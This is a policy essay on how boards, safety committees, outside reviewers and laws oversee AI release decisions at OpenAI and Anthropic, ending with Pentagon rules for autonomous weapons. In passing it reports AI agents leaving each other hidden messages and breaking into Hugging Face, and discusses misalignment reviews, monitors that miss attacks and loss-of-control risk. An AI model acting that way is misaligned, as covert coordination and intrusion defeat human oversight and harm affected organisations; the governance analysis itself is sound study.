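In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the SSC had ever halted a release or required changes, because its proceedings were confidential. Testifying under oath in Musk's lawsuit on 12 May 2026, he said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee had also delayed a model by asking for information or more data before its final review. According to Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, Kolter added that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

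Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that a body above management has changed release dates at a leading AI developer. He testified for OpenAI's side and had a reason to present the committee as effective, but he gave a specific number under oath. The informal delays also show that a committee with the right to demand evidence can use it to delay a release, as long as management waits for the committee's final review before launching.

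Kolter's testimony doesn't identify the models, the length of the delays or the safety problems involved, so the lack of resistance is hard to interpret. Management may have accepted the committee's authority even when a delay was expensive, or the requests may have been for a few days that management could easily spare. The committee could also be asking for too little.

The testimony predates the Hugging Face incident, so it doesn't cover the committee's hardest period. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, management announced the decision. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns voiced by the company's researchers and doesn't mention the SSC. The committee may have asked for the delay, agreed to it or only heard about it. TechCrunch noted that month that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents.

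### Staff, conflicts and a new member

Not For Private Gain objects to part-time members, missing staff and overlapping boards, all of which could affect whether the SSC can use its powers. The committee was supposed to have regular contact with OpenAI's safety teams, which would give it access to expertise. But those teams report to the executives whose decisions the committee reviews, and may hesitate to volunteer bad news about a launch their managers want.

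The memorandum offers a remedy for the staffing problem by requiring the company to give the foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is needed, the foundation's board decides. The board, as the SSC's parent body, could therefore require the company to provide a team of analysts for the committee. No such demand has been made public. The foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September.

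Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the trial whether the foundation had staff dedicated to safety research. He replied that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain sees this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have lost sight of the foundation's oversight role. The question was about research, so his answer may not reflect his view of oversight. But a chair who thinks of the foundation mainly as a grantmaker has less reason to ask for safety analysts.

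The overlap between the boards makes such a demand less likely, since most of the directors who would make it would also receive it. The memorandum requires yearly training on their separate duties, but the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers provide it. Some directors also have business interests tied to OpenAI's growth. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, reports that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the agreements, and that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras. Although a chip contract isn't a release decision, a supplier's shareholders gain if its largest customers keep growing. D'Angelo was also one of the SSC's original independent members.

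OpenAI addressed part of this criticism on 9 September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, helped develop methods for training models from human feedback, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment gave the foundation its second director outside the company's board, about six weeks before the deadline in the agreements. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum, since nine of the foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards.

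Christiano's appointment changes the committee more than the board. If the other four members are still in place, two of the committee's five members now sit only on the foundation's board, and a full vote can no longer end in a tie. Christiano can also judge technical evidence without relying on the company to explain it. He was still advising the US government's centre for AI standards when he joined, and the foundation says he will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal limits one conflict of interest, but the advisory role is another job, so the committee is still short of time.

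In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He said he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's practices in particular, and that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The SSC's record is thin by that standard, because outsiders cannot check which models it delayed or why.

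Such frankness can have legal consequences. California's complaint quotes a warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and attributes it to current and former OpenAI employees. The same sentence appears in Christiano's statement. Lawyers might reasonably advise the next director to say less in public, which would make the committee even harder to judge.

### What Anthropic's board and trust can stop

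Anthropic leaves ordinary release decisions with management. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether development or deployment may go ahead. After deciding, they share their decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which both have a right to this information. The policy doesn't specify what happens if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagree.

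The timing weakens that right further. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each new model, so the board and trust could receive the full analysis of a model well after its launch. The company does publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those already analysed. If it concludes that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks, it allows itself 30 days from then to publish one. The LTBT's regular briefings could fill some of these gaps, depending on how frequent and candid they are.

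The board and the trust must both approve a decision in advance only when a comparison with other developers plays a major role in it. Management judges, at least at first, how large that role is. An executive who expects a refusal could therefore justify the decision on other grounds and avoid needing their approval.

Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) request outside reviews, which are a stronger way to demand evidence. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on companies like it for their income, and they see the report with almost no redactions. This gives trustees a source of information that management doesn't control. Before then, management had to commission a review only if a report on a highly capable model left out information that readers needed to assess the risk.

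But an outside review may currently come too late to stop a release, and is more likely to influence later decisions. Reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board and trust do and have 30 days to comment, so their findings may arrive 37 days after the trustees receive the report. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to hold a release in the meantime. The company says it will try to have future reviews finished before the board and trust consider a report, and may later make this a rule.

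Delaware law places a company's affairs under the direction of its board, so Anthropic's directors could order management to halt a launch even if the policy didn't call for it. The trust has no such general authority. If the board lets a dangerous launch proceed, the trustees can elect different directors, who would then have to stop it. The trustees could replace directors in time for a decision expected in three months, but probably not for one expected within days.

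The board also approves changes to the policy and only has to consult the trust first, so the directors could formally remove the trust's right to request reviews. But the trust elects most of the directors, which gives them reason to be cautious about doing so.

According to Fortune's report on Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026, a single share held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the board seats that the trust fills. That control ends if fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days. Outside investors who wanted a faster launch could therefore neither outvote the founders nor choose most of the directors. However, the founders include chief executive Dario Amodei, so the structure protects the trust from investors better than from management. The trust's power has no end date but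 can be amended, and the amendment rules would matter a great deal in a serious dispute.

| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | Management briefs the SSC on major releases, and its chair may attend the company's board meetings | The chief executive and the RSO share approved Risk Reports with the board and the LTBT |
| To demand more evidence | The SSC, whose questions have delayed releases | The board through management, and the LTBT through an outside review |
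| To delay or reverse a release | The SSC, which can halt a release outright | The board, under its general authority |
| To approve in advance | The SSC, under an unpublished contract | The board and the LTBT jointly, when comparison with other developers plays a major role |
| To replace those who decide | The foundation's board appoints and removes the company's directors, who can replace the chief executive | The LTBT elects most of the directors, who can replace the chief executive |

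OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets "the board" reverse a decision, but it was written before the split into two boards. The foundation's board has the stronger claim to this power because it appoints the company's directors and includes the SSC. Nine people sit on both boards, so a disagreement between them is unlikely, but the framework should still specify which board decides.

Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic require its board to approve the deployment of any model above a certain level of capability. This would add little work, since the directors already receive the reports. If the directors were slow or poorly informed, the launch would be delayed until they approved it, whereas today it can go ahead without them. Directors who have to approve every model in a busy year may stop reading the reports closely, so the threshold should be high enough to make these votes rare.

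### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors used the most drastic of these powers and removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Within five days, Altman had an agreement to return, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

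The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman but had long been poorly informed. Helen Toner, one of the four, testified in 2026 that she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, reports that Toner was not surprised, since she was used to the board "not being very informed about things", and that she concluded Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee him. A board cannot delay or reverse a launch if it first hears of the model when the public is already using it.

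The dismissal did not change any known release decision. OpenAI had announced GPT-4 Turbo 11 days earlier, and the model stayed available. Toner attributed the dismissal to a pattern of behaviour rather than a single act. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for a later board, found that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, the directors also acted quickly and did not warn important stakeholders, conduct a full inquiry or give Altman a chance to respond. The directors' defenders can reply that a board that distrusts its chief executive has good reason not to warn him.

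Removing the chief executive is an unreliable way to override a release decision, because the successor may launch the same model. Removal also affects everything else the chief executive does, so employees, investors and customers with no view on the model may still oppose the dismissal. In OpenAI's case, staff could leave for a company that already had access to OpenAI's technology, which could have left the directors in charge of a company with few employees.

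The dismissal might have lasted if the directors had collected documents, chosen a successor whom staff trusted and explained their reasons on the first day. But these steps take weeks, so directors cannot use a well-prepared dismissal to stop a launch that is days away. The threat of dismissal may still make an executive more careful, though probably less so after a dismissal has publicly failed.

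The overseers also took a personal risk. Toner resigned from the board after Altman's return, while D'Angelo, who had voted with her, stayed. According to WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’* (2026), Brockman testified that he had supported removing Toner. He had also supported removing D'Angelo, or at least excluding him from some matters, after his company, Quora, launched a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT. The concern about D'Angelo was reasonable, since a director with a competing product has a conflict of interest. But executives who can exclude directors can use that power against those most likely to object.

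The SSC's two formal requests for delay were a much smaller remedy than dismissing a chief executive. Nobody had to find a successor, and a later launch date gave the staff no reason to revolt. If the directors who learned of the GPT-4 test in India had been able to order a two-week halt and a review, they could have responded to that breach when they learned of it. Instead, they could complain to Altman or dismiss him, and by the time they dismissed him, they were acting on a year of accumulated distrust that was hard to explain to others.

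### An auditor who reports to the board

Directors need to know when to use even a modest remedy, but at both companies they receive most of their information from management, and an executive may leave something out without intending to deceive them. Jonas Schuett proposes a partial solution in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's procedures for managing risk work and whether people follow them. They are independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. Banks and other large companies already use them.

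For release decisions, an auditor could pick several recent models and follow each one from the first test to the launch. The auditor would check whether required reviews took place, whether the report to the board included the testers' doubts, and whether someone with the right authority approved each exception. Schuett argues that this would give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and of the company's efforts to control them, and that employees with concerns could also go to the auditors. An engineer who noticed agents leaving each other messages could then tell someone other than the managers responsible for the test.

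Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance with the policy about once a year and gives its board quarterly updates on reports of possible violations. If a report concerns the RSO, at least one board member must receive it. But the yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound. OpenAI promised the attorneys general that its company board would have an audit and risk committee of only independent directors. Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committee exists. Even if it does, auditors who examine release decisions should also report to the SSC, which has the power to act on their findings.

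Schuett accepts that internal audit adds friction, that management can capture it, and that its value depends on auditors who can recognise a bad practice. Such auditors are hard to find in AI, because few people can tell whether a dangerous-capability test was thorough, and most of them already build or test models. An audit also comes too late for many launches. A yearly check in December would have found the missed warnings of May and June 2026 long after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. Auditors would need continuous access to incident records and the right to contact a director the same day. The board should appoint them, set their pay and be the only body that can dismiss them, to keep management from capturing them.

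## What must be written down to justify a decision

An auditor can check a release decision only if somebody wrote it down. A complete file contains what the decision-maker knew (including the weaknesses of the tests), why that evidence supported the decision, and any rule or recommendation the decision-maker set aside, with the reason.

In the invented case, the score of 48% is evidence, and "The model is below the limit, so ordinary safeguards are enough" is a reason. A file with only these two entries could look complete, even though it would omit that the advisory body had asked for two more weeks of tests and the chief executive had refused. Developers and legislators have written detailed rules about evidence, fewer about reasons and very few about departures.

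### OpenAI's two sets of records

The Preparedness Framework has OpenAI document the Safety Advisory Group's decision and reasoning, so the company's files should contain the advice in full. OpenAI's public account of a major deployment must also include any "decisive" context. A rejected recommendation might qualify, but OpenAI judges what was decisive and may redact or summarise what it publishes.

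The Frontier Governance Framework requires a fuller account of the reasons. It commits OpenAI to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. If a company cleared a model partly because it could not browse the internet, for example, the file should list browsing as a change that would require reconsidering the decision. Staff who later add a browsing tool would then know that the original decision depended on the model not having one.

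For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI updates its report to regulators if it has reasonable grounds to believe something has materially undermined the basis for accepting the risks, such as further training or a serious incident. Every six months, it also considers updating the report for its most capable models. It can skip that update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. A company that releases models in quick succession could use the last exception often.

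Neither framework has an obvious place for an override. Under the newer one, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose residual risk is unacceptable. A chief executive who rejects the SAG's finding that safeguards are inadequate would therefore have to write that the risk is acceptable. The SAG's recommendations are supposed to inform the justification, so a careful author would mention the disagreement, but an author could also cite the SAG's analysis and leave out its conclusion.

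### Anthropic's reports and their readers

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover the threats the company considered, the evidence on each model, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. They must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and why. Readers can then dispute the company's account of the benefits as well as of the risk.

In each report, Anthropic must also discuss its decisions since the last report to use certain models internally, how it made them, and whether they still seem reasonable given what it has learned. It must describe noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from those it had reported earlier. This is the closest requirement in either company's rules to a record of departures, but it covers only departures from Anthropic's stated practices. If the chief executive and the RSO reject a colleague's objection, the objection goes to the board and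 the LTBT with the other internal feedback, and Anthropic does not have to publish it.

The August 2026 report contained a serious correction. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that an internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging of alerts, and that Anthropic discovered this after its February report. The company then had a model check the old exchanges and found no clearly malicious use, but still raised its estimate of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible".

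Nobody is known to have approved the gap, so it was probably an error rather than a waiver. Written reasons could not have prevented it, because a writer who wrongly believes the filters are running will report that they are. But the earlier estimate was on record, so readers could see that Anthropic had changed it and ask why.

The public reads a redacted version of these reports. Anthropic may remove material for reasons including legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy, and it discloses that each redaction exists, usually with a brief justification. Since July 2026 it has promised the full text to at least 200 employees. Before then, all staff with regular clearance received it. The change protects sensitive details but leaves fewer people able to notice if the public version is misleading.

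Outside reviewers can partly make up for this. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered the February report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The terms for such reviews have varied a good deal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal August report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any of the text. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That speaks well of Anthropic in this case, but if a company vetoes a review, the public may never learn that it existed.

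In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of reviewers, the lowest of which needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in that tier, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has therefore kept the most control over publication about these weapons, the subject on which it had to correct itself.

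METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) shows what a reviewer can do with a detailed record. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. If Anthropic had recorded only its conclusion, METR could have agreed or disagreed with it, but could not have identified the step in the argument that it doubted.

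### When a competitor's conduct counts as a reason

Both companies let a rival's behaviour affect how careful they have to be. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards in a risk area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must also meet three conditions.

1. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
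2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The second condition is the only place where the framework expressly requires OpenAI to announce that it is relaxing a safeguard requirement.

The argument for such an exception is that an attacker needs only one poorly protected model, so if nine are already available, a tenth adds little danger. But all ten developers can make this argument about their own models, and each may be right, even though withdrawing all ten models would remove most of the danger. OpenAI's third condition slows a race to the bottom, but it sets no fixed minimum. If a rival's filters stopped 40% of dangerous requests, filters that stopped 45% would satisfy the third condition, and OpenAI would have to rely on the first condition to rule them out.

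OpenAI can also take rivals into account in an ordinary review, where the framework doesn't require a public notice. When the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, one factor it weighs is the risk that other companies' models already create. The SAG could therefore accept weaker protection for a new model partly because of a competitor, and OpenAI could argue that it had never used the exception.

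If Anthropic finds that the risk from the whole industry is high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers, its Risk Report must also compare its models and safeguards with theirs and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must set out the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the comparison matters but doesn't play a "major role", Anthropic must still write this analysis, but it doesn't need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

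In some of its other commitments, Anthropic promises more caution based on what its competitors can do. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it promises to delay its own work until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, it promises to match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary.

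OpenAI must confirm what a competitor did before it relaxes its safeguards, so the stricter rule stands while it is uncertain. Uncertainty has the opposite effect at Anthropic, whose promise to delay applies only if it has good evidence about its competitors. Without that evidence, Anthropic uses its own judgment, and its policy still allows it to pause.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy, as Williams and Freund describe them, committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the new version relies on flexible "strong arguments" and that Anthropic can change it at any time, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company. That seems right, and it makes the written reasons more important, because outsiders no longer have a fixed limit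 to check a decision against and can assess only the argument for it.

### What the EU Code and state laws require

The EU Code of Practice has the most demanding rules on how companies must justify their decisions. Under Measure 7.2, a company's report on a model must give a detailed justification for accepting the model's risks, including the safety margins, and must describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The company must also describe how it decided to proceed and whether outside input informed the decision. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework repeats the first two requirements almost word for word but omits the requirement to describe how the company made its decision.

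The EU's AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market. A company may deliver the full version up to 15 business days late, but only if it first provides an interim report that includes its reasons for proceeding. The public gets a summary at most. Under the Code, companies must also keep track of "key decisions" in their risk management so that they can show them to the AI Office on request. Overruling safety advisers would almost certainly count as a key decision, but the Code doesn't require the company to describe it as an override.

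The Code is voluntary, so the fines come from the AI Act. They can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The same fines apply to a company that gives misleading information in answer to a formal request.

California's SB 53 requires developers to write down less of their reasoning. By the time a large developer deploys a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework, but it doesn't have to explain why it decided to deploy. It must also send summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. If it redacts a published document, it must describe and justify the redaction as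 far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Violating SB 53 can bring a fine of up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue. The law also forbids large developers to make false or misleading statements about how they comply with their frameworks. A company whose framework required its advisers' approval could therefore break the law by falsely claiming to have it, but it would be much harder to penalise a company for leaving its advisers' objection out of its public report.

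Whether a state can enforce a company's promise to document its decisions depends largely on which framework the company has chosen for legal purposes. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi lists criticisms from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who objects that Anthropic's separate compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, California might be unable to use SB 53 to enforce Anthropic's promise to review past internal decisions in its Risk Reports.

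New York's amended RAISE Act largely follows California's approach, but its fines match those in Illinois's SB 315, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's yearly audits may do more to reveal departures from safety advisers' recommendations. An auditor who finds that a company ignored a recommendation when it launched will presumably ask why. This could lead companies to start recording their reasons for such departures, even though the statute doesn't mention these records.

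None of these four sets of rules requires a company to record an override as an override.

### Waivers in civilian agencies

The US government's rules for its own use of AI are stricter about exceptions. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices such as testing before use, an impact assessment and human oversight. It doesn't apply to national security systems.

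An agency's chief AI officer may waive one of these practices for a particular system, but only after making a written determination based on a risk assessment of that system. The officer must find that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must also track all waivers, reassess them if conditions change significantly, and report each one to OMB within 30 days with its scope, justification and supporting evidence.

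Suppose a benefits agency wants to use a fraud detector before completing the required tests. To justify a waiver, the officer would have to explain why waiting would be more dangerous or would seriously disrupt the agency's work. Being behind schedule would not be enough. OMB would learn of the waiver even if nobody complained.

The memorandum also requires each impact assessment to include a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system, and the signature of the person who accepts the risk. OpenAI's framework assigns the chief executive or a designee to accept risk but doesn't require a signature. The federal rules apply to agencies that use AI, so they don't cover a developer's decision to launch a model.

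| Rules | Evidence | Reasons for the decision | Reasons for a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Test results and safeguards | The SAG's reasoning, and published reasoning for major launches | Only when a competitor's release leads OpenAI to lower its safeguards |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Results of risk assessments | Why the risk is acceptable, and when that would change | None specified for a single release |
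| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Test results, safeguards and remaining risk | Why benefits justify the risk | Changes from reported safeguards, and reliance on competitors |
| EU Code | Full risk assessment | Why the risk is acceptable, when that would change, and how the company decided | Not separately required |
| California and New York | Published summaries | Not required for a single release | Not required for a single release |
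| Illinois | Material for the auditor | Not expressly required | Not expressly required |
| M-25-21 | Impact assessment | Expected benefits, and a signature accepting the risk | Written determination for each waiver |

### A record of an invented override

A usable override record can fit on one page. The example below returns to the chief executive who launches on Thursday although the advisory body wants two more weeks of tests. It assumes that the model completed 96 of the 200 hacking tasks in the test.

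| Item | Entry | Do existing rules require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Release the model on Thursday to existing business customers | Partly. The EU Code requires an account of how the company decided. |
| Advice set aside | On Wednesday the advisory body recommended two more weeks of tests before any release | No. OpenAI keeps the advice, but nobody has to state that the decision went against it. |
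| Evidence | The model completed 48% of the tasks, and the limit is 50%. Testers had two days. | Yes, under both companies' rules and the EU Code. California requires a summary. |
| Reasons | Customers need the model to repair security flaws, and staff can monitor this number of users | Yes, under both companies' rules and the EU Code. |
| Dissent, in the advisers' words | "Two days were too few to find out what the model can do. The monitors missed one in five of our trial attacks." | Partly. Anthropic sends internal feedback to its board and the LTBT. |
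| Residual risk | A customer, or a thief using a customer's account, could attack a company before the monitors react | Yes, under both companies' rules. |
| Person accepting the risk | The chief executive's name and signature, with the time | Only for government agencies, under M-25-21. |
| Interim safeguards | No new accounts, automatic blocking of hacking requests, and a person to check each alert within an hour | Partly. Companies must describe safeguards, but not extra ones to make up for an override. |
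| Expiry date | The permission ends two weeks after launch. Without a new signature, the model goes offline. | No. |
| Conditions for reversal | Withdraw the model the same day after a score of 50% or more, a confirmed attack or a failure of the blocking system | Partly. The EU Code and OpenAI require the conditions under which the reasons would fail, but not a promise to withdraw. |
| Copies | To the advisory body and the board committee on Wednesday evening | Partly. Anthropic informs its board and the LTBT after a Risk Report is approved. |

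The entry on evidence should also say how uncertain the score is. If the 200 tasks are a random sample of the hacking tasks that matter, the standard error of the score is

√(0.48 × 0.52 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points.

The limit is only 2 points above the score, so there is roughly a 29% chance that the model could complete at least half of all such tasks. With 1,000 tasks and the same score of 48%, the standard error would fall to about 1.6 points and that chance to about 10%, so the extra two weeks could be quite informative. These figures assume that the testers drew out everything the model can do, which the advisers doubt.

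The expiry date is the strongest limit on the override. The advisers wanted two weeks, so the record allows the chief executive two weeks of limited release while the tests continue. Continuing the release after that requires a new decision with better evidence. An override without an end date can become normal practice because nobody reviews it.

If the launch included publishing the model's parameters, the entries on expiry and reversal would be useless. The company would then need either much stronger evidence before the launch or a rule requiring the board's consent to override advice against an irreversible release.

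The copies have to go out on Wednesday evening. If the board committee received the page the following week, it would still help an auditor, but it would be too late for the committee to stop the launch.

### Rationalisation and legal caution

An executive who has already decided can nearly always find respectable reasons for the decision. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in October 2026. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he said that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough and that the discussion had to go beyond particular rules and laws to culture. This is a serious objection, because a company could fill in every row of the model record and still ignore its advisers whenever they were inconvenient.

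The August Risk Report offers some evidence of a milder problem. Anthropic asked a copy of its model Claude Mythos 5 to review the section on misalignment, with access to many internal messages, confidential documents and source code. Clubic reports that the model judged the section honest and broadly accurate, but found one passage more reassuring than the full facts supported. The passage relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, but did not mention that it had failed several times. Anthropic's own model is hardly an independent judge, but its criticism is specific enough for a person to check. It also describes a likely problem with written reasons, which can mislead by omission even when every sentence is true.

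Having the advisers write their dissent before the executive writes the reasons can reduce this problem, because the executive then has to answer an existing text and cannot quietly change it. It also helps if the executive includes a prediction in the reasons. Suppose an executive signs ten overrides, each time estimating a 5% chance that one of the conditions for reversal will occur before the permission expires. If the estimates are right and the cases are independent, the chance of four or more reversals is about one in 1,000. A board that saw four would have good grounds to stop trusting the estimates, even if the reasons were well written.

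Lawyers may have the opposite worry, that the records will be too candid. In a lawsuit after an accident, the other side can often demand internal documents, and it would want to use a page headed "advice set aside" as evidence. Advisers might soften their objections, or send them to the company's lawyers in the hope of keeping them confidential. Sending them to lawyers could also hide them from outside reviewers, since NDTV reports that METR's new access to Anthropic excludes legally privileged information.

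But the lack of a record can also hurt an honest executive. In the trial over Musk's lawsuit, whether Altman had been truthful about the lawyers' exempting a model from safety review was still in dispute more than two years later. A signed note from 2023 could have settled the matter, whoever was right. A record made at the time can also show that someone weighed the evidence in good faith. This matters under SB 53, whose ban on false statements exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

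Legislators could reduce the fear further by treating a prompt and accurate record as a reason for a lower penalty. Similarly, pilots in the United States who quickly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a sanction. A company that knowingly accepts a grave risk should not qualify for the lower penalty, because it could then limit its punishment just by filling in the form.

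Most of the written record can stay confidential. The board and the regulator need the details, but the public could learn a lot from two yearly figures. These are how often management overruled its safety advisers, and how many of those decisions ended with the company having to withdraw or restrict the model.

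## Military approval and risk acceptance compared with company practice

The American armed forces have long required a signature from the person who accepts a risk, but no AI developer's framework does. Before a new military system exposes people to a known hazard, a named official has to accept the risk, and greater risks need a more senior official. A weapon that chooses its own targets may also need approval from three of the Pentagon's top leaders, both before the military develops it and before it enters service.

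### Three officials, two approvals

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), its latest public version, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once an operator has activated it. It counts as autonomous even if the operator can watch it and call off an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile sent against a particular formation of tanks is semi-autonomous, but a drone that hunts for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a type of target is too general to count as the operator's selection.

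The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, unless it is exempt. They must verify that the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", keeps attacks within a set time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Approval also requires a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

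The second approval comes before fielding, when the weapon becomes available for real operations. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official, and the three officials now review results instead of plans. They verify that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and that operators have adequate training. They also verify that someone will monitor for changes that could cause failures and that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it doesn't behave as intended. Prototypes in operational use need this approval too, so a service can't avoid the review by calling such a weapon an experiment.

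Each of the three officials can block the weapon, because the service may not develop or field it without all three approvals. The directive has no rule for a split among them. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes a recommendation and one executive decides. The Pentagon also has an advisory body, a working group of officials from the relevant offices. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the directive's 2023 revision, said the group gathers information for the senior reviewers, who are "ultimately making the call", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

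An approved weapon needs both approvals again if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures take it substantially outside what the officials approved. This limits the reuse of an old approval more clearly than OpenAI's phrase "significant new features" does, although "substantially" is still open to interpretation.

### Weapons that don't need senior review

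The directive exempts four groups of weapons, which go through only the ordinary rules on buying, testing and legal review.

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to act autonomously.
2. Weapons under an operator's supervision that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for manual control. They may target only materiel, meaning equipment such as missiles and drones.
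3. Weapons under an operator's supervision that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against materiel.
4. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some jammers.

The defensive exemptions make sense when a missile is seconds away, but defensive weapons can also kill the wrong people. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three airmen. Patriot is much older than the directive, but a new system for the same task could still qualify for an exemption because even a crewed aircraft counts as materiel.

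The semi-autonomous exemption depends on both what a weapon can do and how the military intends to use it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. If a drone's software could pick its own targets but the service buying it plans to have an operator choose each one, the service can treat the drone as semi-autonomous. A commander who later wants to let the drone choose its own targets needs the senior approvals first, and skipping them would be a bypass.

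The directive calls for acquisition rules that require a service to document, before development and again before fielding, why a weapon falls into one of the four exempt groups. In the invented case, the product team that called its model a minor update left no such record. But the service still decides whether its own weapon is exempt, and the working group doesn't advise on whether a review is necessary unless a service asks.

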